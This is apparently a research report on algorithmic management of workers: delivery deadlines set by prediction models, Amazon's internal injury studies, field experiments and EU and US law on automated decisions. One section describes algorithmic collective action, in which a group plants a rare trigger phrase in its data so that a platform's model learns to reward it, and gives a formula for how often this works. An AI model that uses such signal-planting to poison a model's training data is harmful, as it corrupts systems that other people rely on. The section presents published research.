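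The Beijing Review article warns that longer deadlines would lower riders' wages, lead fewer people to take the job and make customers wait longer. Competition for customers may also explain why having two large platforms didn't protect riders. Meituan and Ele.me together hold more than 90% of the market, according to a thesis by Zhang. Under Hardt and colleagues' theorem, neither company would have any power over riders if they could switch freely between two identical employers. But the theorem covers only competition for participants, and delivery platforms also compete for customers, who want their food quickly.

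A platform could get better data by exempting a random group of riders from deadlines and fitting its predictions to their delivery times. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses such "hold-out" groups mainly for hospitals, where they raise an ethical problem because patients in the group may miss out on treatment. Exempting riders from deadlines doesn't raise this problem, because it would only relieve them of pressure. They might still hurry if the platform pays them per delivery, but fear of a penalty would no longer shorten their times.

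### How a group can change a model

Workers can also use retraining for their own purposes. In algorithmic collective action, a group of people coordinate changes to their data so that a model learns something that helps them. These changes take effect only when the firm trains its model on the data, whereas drivers' joint refusals of low offers raise the price of a delivery straight away.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a strategy of planting a signal. For example, on a platform where a model predicts which freelancers will finish on time and recommends them to clients, a group of freelancers could agree to put an unusual but harmless phrase in their profiles whenever they take a job they are sure to finish on time. The model learns that the phrase predicts punctuality. Members can then use the phrase on other jobs, and the model will recommend them.

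If a share α of the training data comes from members, and the signal occurs in a share ξ of ordinary data, the probability that the strategy works is at least

1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

| Members' share of the data (α) | Signal's share of ordinary data (ξ) | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 51% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 1% | 81% |

A very small group can succeed if its signal is rare, because the model learns about the phrase almost entirely from the group. The basic theorem assumes that the firm fits the data perfectly and that members control the outcome as well as the signal, though weaker versions hold without these assumptions. The platform could also notice the phrase and remove it from the model. If outsiders copy the phrase and finish late, the phrase stops predicting punctuality.

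The more a platform's predictions affect people's income, the more a group can earn by influencing those predictions. If a recommendation is worth an extra £40 a week to a freelancer and the group's strategy works 90% of the time, each member gains an average of £36 a week.

Small groups have far less influence over an average. Suppose the delivery deadline has fallen to 35 minutes and riders take 34. If a fifth of them agree to take 40 minutes, the average rises only to 35.2. The slower riders are penalised for lateness, while everyone gets the slightly longer deadline. Planting a signal avoids this problem only if the model treats the signal as a separate pattern.

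Members also take a risk before they know whether the plan will work. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) therefore develops ways for a group to estimate its chances of success by pooling members' data in advance. The paper finds that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to such groups.

Groups trying to influence the same system can make each other less effective. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports experiments with language classification and recommendation systems in which a group's effectiveness could fall from almost 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when a second group was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives each group a way to calculate bounds on its success when it knows only part of what the others are doing. Its tests used simulations, synthetic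 data and US Census data. None of these experiments shows a group of workers changing an employer's model.

### Memory, slow reactions and missing data

Workers' behaviour depends on past targets as well as the current one, but the basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever models came before it. A rider who discovered a shortcut under a 30-minute deadline will still know it when the deadline goes back to 40. If the slowest riders quit under the shorter deadline, relaxing it won't bring them all back, and the average time will stay lower than it was before the change.

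Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey versions of the theory that give the data a memory. In one of them, only some people respond in each period, so that

new data = λ × old data + (1 − λ) × D(θ).

If a new deadline will eventually save eight minutes a trip, and riders make a quarter of the remaining adjustment each week (λ = 0.75), they are two minutes faster after the first week, 3.5 after the second and 4.6 after the third. A platform that judges the change after one week sees only a quarter of its eventual effect. If the platform retrains its model every week, it is always using data from riders who are still adjusting to deadlines set by earlier versions.

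In the basic theory, people can also respond to the exact numbers inside a model, which employers usually keep private. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it more realistic that people react to what they can see, such as their own score or deadline. If so, two models should produce the same behaviour when each gives every worker the same score as the other does, however different they are inside. Some newer versions of the theory assume this and can guarantee that retraining converges under weaker conditions on the loss.

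Real tests are scarce because researchers would need to deploy several models and record how the same population responds to each, which is slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset collected this way. Most experiments instead add an invented reaction to real but static data. Perdomo and colleagues did this with credit records, using a formula for how applicants would change their finances. Such a test can show that an algorithm works if people follow the formula, but not whether people actually follow it.

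Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works on the subject, also found that many proposed solutions have had only theoretical or synthetic tests. They advise against relying on automatic retraining where a model's influence has severe consequences, and recommend that people redesign the model instead. Their examples are credit scores and bail decisions, but a model that can lead to someone losing their job seems to belong in the same group.

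Employers may already hold much of the missing data. A delivery platform that has kept every version of its deadlines, and riders' times under each, has a partial record of its distribution map. But the weather, restaurants and riders will also have changed between versions, so the record would be far more informative if the platform had first introduced some of the new deadlines in randomly chosen districts.

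## Effects on output, injuries and health

The best evidence on output comes from experiments in which researchers randomly chose who would work under a system. The evidence on injuries is weaker and comes mostly from Amazon, where many things changed at once. Employers also tend to introduce measurement, feedback, targets and penalties together, which makes it hard to tell which caused a change, although a few experiments altered only one of them.

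### Work assigned by software

Workers may speed up simply because they believe that an algorithm assigns their work. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, ran a 15-day experiment at a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. Half of the pickers got their lists of items from a machine and half from a person, but both sets of lists followed the same rule. The experiment involved 50 workers, according to Olin Blog (2021), which is published by the business school where some of the researchers work.

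Pickers who used the machine were 15.6 to 17.9% more efficient and rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation. The gain lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different workers gave similar results. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers had led these pickers to believe that an algorithm set their workload. They may have trusted that the work was assigned without favouritism. Pickers in the other group may also have slowed down because they suspected the person of favouritism, which could explain part of the gap. Nobody faced a new target or penalty, and 15 days is too short to show whether the faster pace would tire people out.

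Software did worse when it also changed who got which job. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) studied 95 legal analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, who handled 1,405 cases against firms. Managers assigned cases to 39 of the analysts, while the other 56 got theirs from an algorithm designed to complete as many cases as possible and spread the work evenly.

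Analysts under managers finished about 40% of their cases by the end of the year. The algorithm lowered this by five percentage points, or about 42 of its 833 cases. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from a ten-point fall to no change. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, so the managers' analysts don't seem to have finished more cases by being careless.

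Ferreira and Cermeño León think managers did better because they gave complex cases to experienced analysts. The managers also knew things the algorithm didn't, such as which analysts write well under pressure. But the comparison put the algorithm at a disadvantage. It drew up its lists before the agency had hired 34 of the analysts, and the managers had fewer people to assign than usual, so they could spend longer thinking about each one.

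The same experiment also tested suggested completion dates, which are close to targets without a penalty. The dates appeared in the analysts' spreadsheets for some cases, chosen at random. They raised on-time completion by about four points, although this estimate is only slightly more certain than the other one. The gain was concentrated in cases that managers had assigned.

Workers can also know more than the software about how to do a task. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* examines Alibaba's packing stations, where workers departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. These departures slowed packing overall, but in some cases the worker had more information and found a better solution, which the firm would lose if it penalised every departure.

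### Monitoring and feedback

Ravid, White and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance on average, but they did find that it raises stress. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was more open and less intrusive. An average near zero can hide opposite effects, like those on the remote workers in Kenya and the students who identified coins.

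Monitoring could help more if workers use the results to improve. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study*, describes an experiment that Abdulhalim, Kim and colleagues ran at a US software company. They built a model that uses a call's transcript and features such as interruptions and call length to predict how the customer would rate the call. One group of agents got the company's usual coaching. Others could also open a dashboard with daily feedback, which showed some agents only their own predicted performance and others their team's average as well.

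Offering the dashboard had little effect overall. Agents who chose to look at it improved, but less so if they also saw the team's average. If, for example, a quarter of agents looked and improved by eight points while the rest didn't change, the average gain among everyone with access would be only two points. Even the eight points may overstate the dashboard's effect, because agents who look may be those most determined to improve anyway. An employer who made everyone check their score therefore shouldn't expect the same gain.

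The outcome in this experiment was also the rating that the model predicted. An agent who learned to interrupt less could raise that rating without making customers happier, and only customers' actual ratings could show whether they were happier. Three of the researchers were current or former employees of the company.

Workers' response to feedback can also depend on whether they know its source. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* reports a field experiment in which AI analysis raised employees' productivity by improving the quality of their feedback, but telling them that the feedback came from AI lowered their productivity.

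This seems to contradict the Alibaba experiment, where believing that an algorithm was involved made people faster. But the two systems did different jobs, and a picker may trust a machine to distribute pick lists fairly yet dislike one that judges her performance. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes a similar split in earlier research. Some studies found that AI management reduced motivation because workers thought it couldn't judge them with respect or empathy. Others found higher productivity when workers valued its impartiality, especially if they expected a human manager to be biased.

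Rewards have had a clearer effect on output. A bonus based on fixed target rates raised output by about 12.5% at the warehouse that Abeler and colleagues studied.

| What changed | Who | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent source of the work | 50 pickers at Alibaba | 16–18% more efficient |
| Who got which case | 95 analysts in Peru | 5 points fewer cases on time |
| Suggested dates | The same analysts | 4 points more cases on time |
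| Access to AI feedback | Agents at a US software firm | Little overall |
| Bonus based on a fixed target | Pickers at an online retailer | About 12.5% more |

None of these experiments tested a warning or dismissal for slow work, which Amazon's warehouse workers face. The coin experiment comes closest, but it penalized mistakes rather than slow work.

### Project Soteria

In the spring of 2020, the injury rate at Amazon's warehouses fell to 40% below its 2019 level. Amazon set up an internal study, Project Soteria, to find out why. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the Soteria team examined more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks. They looked for links between injuries and 42 variables, including staffing, the weight workers lifted and warnings for slow work.

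In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring workers' rates, paused automatic warnings for slow work and gave workers unlimited unpaid time off until May. The Soteria team concluded that both the pause in warnings and the extra time off had reduced injuries. At some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slow work and was higher still after a second. The team suspected that stress and fear of dismissal were the cause. They also found that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

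These findings don't prove that warnings cause injuries. A picker with a sore shoulder might slow down, get a warning and report the injury a week later, even if the warning did her no harm. Time off could reduce reports without reducing injuries, because a worker who can stay at home until her back feels better may never report the injury. The pandemic also changed staffing, orders and the layout of work, and the 42 variables may not have captured all of these changes.

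The team asked Amazon to keep the pause in warnings while they studied the question further, and to test more generous time off at some sites. Senior managers rejected both proposals and asked for ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or increasing late deliveries. In August 2020 the team suggested warning only the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%. Amazon used the 3% threshold when it resumed warnings that October, but later went back to 5%.

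The Soteria team also proposed leaving 10 to 15 seconds between the shelves that robots bring to pickers and stowers, to give workers short breaks through the day. In 2022 Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to review the evidence. Core AI found that workers who averaged 250 units an hour had just over half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". Core AI advised against trialling the breaks, and Amazon dropped the plan.

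Core AI's result may have the same flaw as the finding about warnings. If injured workers slow down, slow work will be correlated with injuries even when hurrying caused them. Core AI acknowledged that it couldn't follow individual workers over time, and it had no data on the rates Amazon expected.

Comparing fast and slow workers can't show how a higher target would affect either group. Suppose experienced pickers have three injuries per 100 workers a year when they pick 250 items an hour and four when they pick 280, while new pickers have six at 200 items an hour and eight at 230. The experienced pickers are faster and have fewer injuries, but a higher target would increase injuries in both groups.

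A third Amazon team compared productivity with injuries from January 2017 to April 2022. The team found a strong correlation at robotic warehouses but little or none at several other types of site, and could not explain the difference. An Amazon witness later called this analysis unreliable because it ignored factors such as how long workers had been in the job.

### Project Elderwand

Around 2021, another Amazon team studied how many items a picker at a robotic warehouse can handle before the strain on the lower back becomes excessive. In the study, called Project Elderwand, the team put the limit at 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 a shift, and at some sites they handled more than 3,000.

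The limit's likely effect on injuries is uncertain. The team estimated that it would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, such as strained backs and shoulders, by 19.1%. Since 1,940 is also 19.1% lower than 2,398, the estimate seems to assume that risk falls in proportion to the number of items. The team also reported that every additional 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7 to 0.9%. If this is a percentage of the existing risk, the limit would reduce the risk by only about 3 to 4%.

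To enforce the limit, the team proposed software that would stop giving tasks to pickers who were working too fast and tell them to take a break. Amazon approved a small trial to see whether the software would disrupt its operations. The team had warned that the trial would be too small to show an effect on injuries. Amazon didn't adopt the limit, and one of its witnesses later testified that the software had been unable to enforce it. A trial in which pickers could still exceed the limit provides little evidence about whether keeping to it would protect their backs. Amazon could also have lowered the rates it expects without new software.

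### Amazon's reply

Amazon rejects the committee's claim that its pace of work causes injuries. It argues that if the claim were true, injuries would have risen as deliveries got faster. Instead, its US rate of recordable injuries, which need more than basic first aid, fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023. The rate of lost-time injuries, which keep someone off work for at least a day, fell by 75%. Amazon says it delivers faster because it stores goods closer to customers and has removed steps from the process, not because it pushes people harder.

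If that is right, delivery speed doesn't reliably indicate how fast a picker has to work, so the falling injury rate can't show that a faster pace is safe. Starting from 2019 also makes Amazon's improvement look larger, because its recordable rate had risen by 24% over the previous two years. From 2017 to 2023, the rate fell by only about 10%.

Amazon calls Project Soteria outdated, inaccurate and "analytically unsound", and says it never used the work. It adds that its economists reviewed the methods and found them flawed. But the Core AI report dealt only with the proposal to slow the robots, and it came two years after managers rejected the earlier proposals out of concern for productivity. In testimony in 2023, a Core AI economist did dispute the finding about warnings. Amazon says Project Elderwand was a routine effort to improve safety and that the trial showed forced breaks were ineffective.

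A judge also ruled in Amazon's favour after Washington state's safety regulator accused the company of knowingly putting workers at risk. After six weeks of testimony from employees, ergonomists and other experts, the judge cancelled the citations and ruled that the regulator had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. The ruling does not prove that the pace is safe, but the judge heard the criticisms of Soteria directly, while the Senate staff had only a limited set of Amazon's documents.

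Amazon points out that the committee interviewed 135 people out of a US workforce of more than 800,000, and that the company can't check anonymous accounts. The interviews are therefore a poor basis for estimating how common injuries are, but these objections don't apply to Soteria or Elderwand, which were Amazon's own projects.

The company calls its performance expectations reasonable because it bases them on what a site's workers achieve in a given week. But people can keep up a pace for a week that would injure them over a year, and the expected pace can rise when injured workers leave.

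Amazon also describes physical changes that don't require a slower pace. Its software now directs workers to pick and stow items between shoulder and mid-thigh height. Amazon says this reduced cumulative forces by an average of 5% on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder. Some sites have adjustable workstations and carts that raise containers to a comfortable height. The committee accuses the company's on-site clinics of delaying outside treatment, which could keep injuries out of the official figures. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation of its records found only small clerical errors.

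### How the injury rates compare

Amazon's warehouses have much higher injury rates than other US warehouses, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025). The centre is a coalition of trade unions that wants Amazon's workers to organise, but its figures come from the injury reports that employers file with OSHA, the federal safety regulator. The Senate committee's staff also found that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of other warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

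| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | Amazon warehouses | Other US warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| All recordable injuries, 2023 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| All recordable injuries, 2024 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Serious injuries, 2024 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

Amazon prefers to compare its injury rate with that of warehouses with at least 1,000 employees, because the buildings it includes in this comparison average 1,400. The average rate for such warehouses was 5.4 in 2023, but Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in them, so the average mostly reflects Amazon's own rate. In a separate category for courier and delivery sites, Amazon's 2023 rate was 6.3, compared with an industry average of 9.7.

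In these figures, an injury is serious if the worker misses work or has to move to lighter duties. Most serious injuries at Amazon lead to lighter duties. The Nation (2024) reports that 5.1 per 100 Amazon warehouse workers had an injury of this kind, compared with 1.6 per 100 at other warehouses. Amazon told the magazine that the categories are subjective and that competitors use different reporting codes.

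Lost-time injuries, which keep people off work, fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers across all Amazon's warehouses and delivery sites between 2020 and 2024, while injuries that led to lighter duties rose from 3.3 to 4.5. Lighter work may be better for an injured worker than staying at home, and it may also mean the injury is less severe. But if Amazon now gives lighter work to people it would once have sent home, its lost-time rate falls even if just as many get hurt. Managers held responsible for an injury rate can therefore improve it without making the work safer.

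Amazon's more recent figures show that its recordable injury rate at US warehouses fell by another 16% in 2025, while its lost-time rate didn't change. A 16% fall from the union coalition's figure of 6.2 would give a rate of about 5.2, still well above the 3.7 at other warehouses in 2024. Injuries across US private industry also fell in 2025, for the third year in a row, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025*.

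### Why the rates can't isolate the effect of targets

Amazon's warehouses differ from others in more than their targets. They may handle different goods, hire more new workers or record injuries more carefully. They also use more than a million robots. International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study that found 77% more non-severe injuries at the company's robotic warehouses than at its others, but fewer severe ones. Pickers walk less when robots bring shelves to them, but they then repeat the same few movements all day. Even a comparison between Amazon's own warehouses therefore mixes the effect of the targets with the effect of the work itself.

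Injuries also rise in Amazon's busiest weeks. The company recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of its Prime Day sale in July 2024, up from 770 the week before. These figures do not adjust for hours worked, and Amazon imposes mandatory overtime at such times. If total hours rose by a third that week, injuries per hour barely changed. If hours rose by less, the work became more dangerous, perhaps because people were tired or in a hurry.

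A randomised trial could separate the effect of the targets from the effect of the penalties for missing them. Amazon could randomly assign warehouses to three groups. The first would suspend warnings for slow work but keep the same scanners, tasks and expected rates. The second would lower the expected rates but keep the warnings. The third would change nothing, for comparison.

Such a trial would have to be large. If the usual rate is six injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, the trial would need roughly 11,000 full-time workers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% fall. It would need even more because people at the same warehouse share its hazards. Amazon had the equivalent of about 650,000 full-time workers at its US warehouses and delivery sites in 2024. Researchers should also ask workers confidentially about pain, since people may report more injuries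 once they no longer fear a warning.

### Stress and exhaustion

Evidence on strain comes mainly from surveys, which can show that strain is correlated with monitoring but not that monitoring causes it. Eurofound's survey found more job strain among employees whose performance a computer program monitors. But employers may monitor already stressful jobs more closely, and workers who feel under pressure may notice the monitoring more. The meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues is better evidence because it also includes experiments.

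Workers' accounts suggest how a penalty could lead to both stress and injury. Many told the Senate committee that they feared discipline for missing their rate, and that this fear made them work faster and less safely. Some skipped precautions such as using a ladder properly or asking a colleague to help with a heavy item. These workers volunteered to speak to the committee, so their accounts can't show how many others do the same.

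*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025) claims that strong algorithmic control can go well with supportive management if the rules are clear. It is based on a survey of 464 Indian gig workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and parcel delivery. The workers answered questions about how supportive the platform's practices were, such as training and pay, how closely its algorithm controlled their work, and how well they performed and felt.

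Supportive practices were associated with better performance at every level of control, in part because workers felt that they and the platform owed each other loyalty. The indirect link through this sense of mutual loyalty was about half as strong under medium control (0.041) as under low (0.088) or high control (0.092). The corresponding link to wellbeing hardly varied with the level of control. Arunkumar and colleagues argue that medium control confuses people, while strict control with clear rules lets them see how to succeed.

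Arunkumar and colleagues' data don't test the part about clear rules because, as they acknowledge, their questionnaire mainly measured how intense the control was, not how well workers understood it. Workers also rated their own performance, and everyone answered only once, so people who felt well treated may have given more favorable answers to every question. The dip at medium levels of control disappeared when the researchers used a simpler, linear method to adjust for differences between workers. They take this as a sign the linear method is too crude, but it also means the result depends on the choice of method. Even if the dip is real, it shows how well supportive practices work under different levels of control, not whether control itself makes workers healthier or more exhausted.

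### Combinations that helped and combinations that did harm

Software seems to work best when it gives people useful information and leaves them some choice. In Peru, suggested dates helped most where managers had matched cases to analysts. At the US software company, feedback helped agents who chose to look at it, and comparison with colleagues made it less useful. Neither study measured workers' health.

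Rest and variety may let a warehouse keep a demanding rate with fewer injuries. Between April and June 2021, the Soteria team tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington state. Pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on a different task, and their musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. Their average rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The trial covered one site for three months, so chance could explain part of the result. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made the scheme permanent, though the company has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation.

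The Soteria team also calculated what it would take to raise the rate for pickers from 282 to 341 items an hour without causing more injuries. By their calculation, Amazon would have to fill every post, increase unpaid time off by more than 600% and issue many more warnings. The need for more staff and rest is plausible, but the number of extra warnings is doubtful because the team also found that warnings are associated with a higher risk of injury.

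A high target, a penalty for missing it and too little time to work safely are probably the most harmful combination, although no experiment has tested all three together. Training can't do much about the lack of time. In 2023 Amazon approved a trial of holding safety meetings for newer workers every two weeks instead of every four, and concluded that the more frequent meetings reduced musculoskeletal disorders. The meetings include videos on how to lift a box. One worker told the committee that everyone at the warehouse knew they couldn't meet the rate if they lifted that way.

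## Legal limits on automated targets

No single law covers the process from measurement to dismissal. Data protection law limits what employers may record and keep, some US states regulate warehouse quotas, and several EU laws deal with automated decisions about workers.

| Law | Whom it protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone whose personal data an organisation uses | Applies since 2018 |
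| California's warehouse quota law, AB 701 | Workers at large warehouse employers | In force since 2022 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms | Four of 27 states met the deadline of 2 December |
| EU AI Act, employment duties | Workers managed with AI | Postponed to December 2027 |
| EU Quality Jobs Act | Employees in general | Planned; the Commission hoped to adopt its proposal in early December |

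### What employers may record and keep

The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data and forbids organisations from keeping more data than they need. On 27 December 2023 the French regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, mainly for breaking these two rules. It objected to three indicators that tracked very fast scans and gaps between scans, and to Amazon keeping every worker's detailed figures for 31 days.

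Amazon relied on its "legitimate interest" in quality and safety as the legal basis for the indicators. CNIL found the monitoring too intrusive for that purpose. The fast-scan indicator let Amazon check every stowed item to the nearest second, and under the other two, a worker might have to justify a pause of just over a minute. Amazon also had plenty of other live data. It tracked 43 quality indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer, and supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan and the number of items scanned in the last hour.

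Amazon said the idle-time indicator was meant to find problems in the supply chain. But it promised to switch off the fast-scan signal and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30, SecurityWeek reported.

In December 2025 France's highest administrative court ruled that all three indicators were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land, the court found that the fast-scan indicator helped identify errors and didn't make anyone work at a particular speed. It considered the idle-time indicator proportionate because shorter pauses didn't trigger it. Amazon could therefore presumably go back to the ten-minute threshold. The court upheld the finding on storage because Amazon hadn't shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days.

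Neither decision limited how fast Amazon can expect people to work. CNIL accepted that the company's high performance targets could justify the scanners. It suggested that weekly statistics would be enough to assess workers, but those would still let Amazon identify the slowest 5%.

Deleting detailed work logs can hurt a worker who wants to dispute a warning. If she missed her rate three weeks ago because a conveyor stopped, the weekly figure shows only that she was slow. The log might have shown that everyone on the line stopped scanning at the same moment.

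### Warehouse quotas in the United States

California's AB 701 applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 at warehouses across the state. It defines a quota as a speed or amount of work that workers must meet or risk punishment. Employers must give each worker a written description of every quota and the penalty for missing it. A worker who believes that a quota has made her miss a break or work unsafely can request 90 days of her own speed data. In France, a warehouse may have to delete this kind of record.

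The law bars quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet (including the walk there) or complying with health and safety law. It sets no maximum speed. Suppose a warehouse worker can stow at most 300 items an hour. A target of 300 for every hour on the clock leaves no time for a ten-minute rest, because she would stow only 250 items in an hour that included one. If the target counts only the time she spends working, she can take the break and still meet it, so the rule on breaks allows it, however tired she is by the end of the shift. To challenge it, she would have to show that the pace broke safety law, which is much harder to prove than a missed break.

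In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner announced fines of $5.9 million against Amazon for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, or about $100 each. The commissioner faulted Amazon for not giving workers written notice of their quotas, rather than for setting them too high. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas, and appealed.

The case matters beyond the money because Amazon also ranks workers against one another. The company can't announce the cut-off for the slowest 5% in advance, but it could disclose the 5% rule and the previous week's cut-off. If a ranking didn't count as a quota, any warehouse could avoid the law by replacing its fixed rates with a ranking.

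New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed laws similar to California's. Minnesota's also requires the state to investigate a warehouse if its injury rate is at least 30% above the average for its industry. Amazon's falling injury rate is poor evidence that such laws work, because it is a national figure and the company measures the fall from 2019, before California passed the first of them. A better test would compare one company's warehouses on both sides of a state border, before and after one state changed its law.

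### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An employer can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human review it.

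In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty for breaking this rule at work. The authority handles complaints about Uber from across the EU because the company's European head office is in Amsterdam. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers when it detected possible fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and permanently closed their accounts if the ratings stayed low. Uber also failed to tell drivers enough about this. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022.

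Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It told Reuters that it no longer closes accounts permanently through software alone and that drivers can contest a suspension (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). Three earlier Dutch fines against the company are also unresolved (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). The €825 million fine doesn't compensate the drivers, who would have to claim their lost income separately.

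An employer can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a manager approve the software's recommendations. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, Article 22 may still apply when a supervisor signs every warning the software drafts. But SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies, and a court might treat a single employer's software and managers differently.

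Discrimination law can also restrict what a score takes into account, whoever makes the final decision. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system gave couriers less access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites the case as an example of how an algorithm can punish collective action. A human reviewer who applied the same rule wouldn't have solved that problem.

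### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems evaluate their performance and to consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. Only a human may decide to suspend a worker or close their account. The platform must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect. It must also answer a request for a review within two weeks, while a driver in Washington state may wait months for an answer.

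Platforms also may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, or use automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. The second rule comes closest to limiting targets. A courier could argue that ever-shorter deadlines put undue pressure on her, although the directive doesn't say how short a deadline must be to break the rule.

The rule on undue pressure covers only workers with an employment relationship, and most platforms treat their workers as self-employed. The directive therefore presumes that someone is an employee if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees are also entitled to the minimum wage. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum.

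A Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas suggests why a human decision might help. Nearly a third of respondents said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of this group were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey figure is a better guide to how often such decisions are wrong than the 80% of appeals that drivers won in Washington, because it includes people who never appealed. But it relies on what workers reported, and they can't always tell whether software made the decision.

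Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic comply with parts of it, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. On the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. France had said that it would be late. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions fear some of the countries that missed the deadline will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law.

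The delay matters because people generally can't use a directive in court against a private company until their state has turned it into national law. A courier in Berlin can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly, but not yet on the directive's presumption of employment. The Court of Justice can fine states that miss the deadline, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delay over a directive on whistleblowers. These fines go to the EU rather than to workers.

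Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, had urged the government to present a bill before the deadline. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support the Bundesrat's suggestion that food delivery platforms should have to employ couriers directly. Otherwise, a courier may have a contract with a small subcontractor while the platform's app directs her work, so employee status alone doesn't make the platform responsible for her.

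### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to evaluate performance, to allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or to decide on promotion or dismissal. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027.

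These duties also won't cover every system that sets a target. A program that follows rules written entirely by people isn't AI under the Act, so an employer could use one to warn everyone whose rate stays below 90 without triggering the duties. A courier platform that predicts each delivery time with a learned model would probably be covered. If the platform replaced the model with a plain average of recent times, it might avoid the Act, although the deadline would still shrink as riders sped up.

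One part of the EU's AI Act, already in force since February 2025, bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers software that judges a call-centre agent's mood by her tone of voice, but not software that looks for sympathetic phrases in a transcript, because text isn't biometric data. Both tools may feed into the same empathy score.

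### Automated discipline in California

In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. Where software was the main basis for the decision, a person would have had to gather other evidence, such as supervisors' assessments. Employers would also have had to tell workers about the software in advance.

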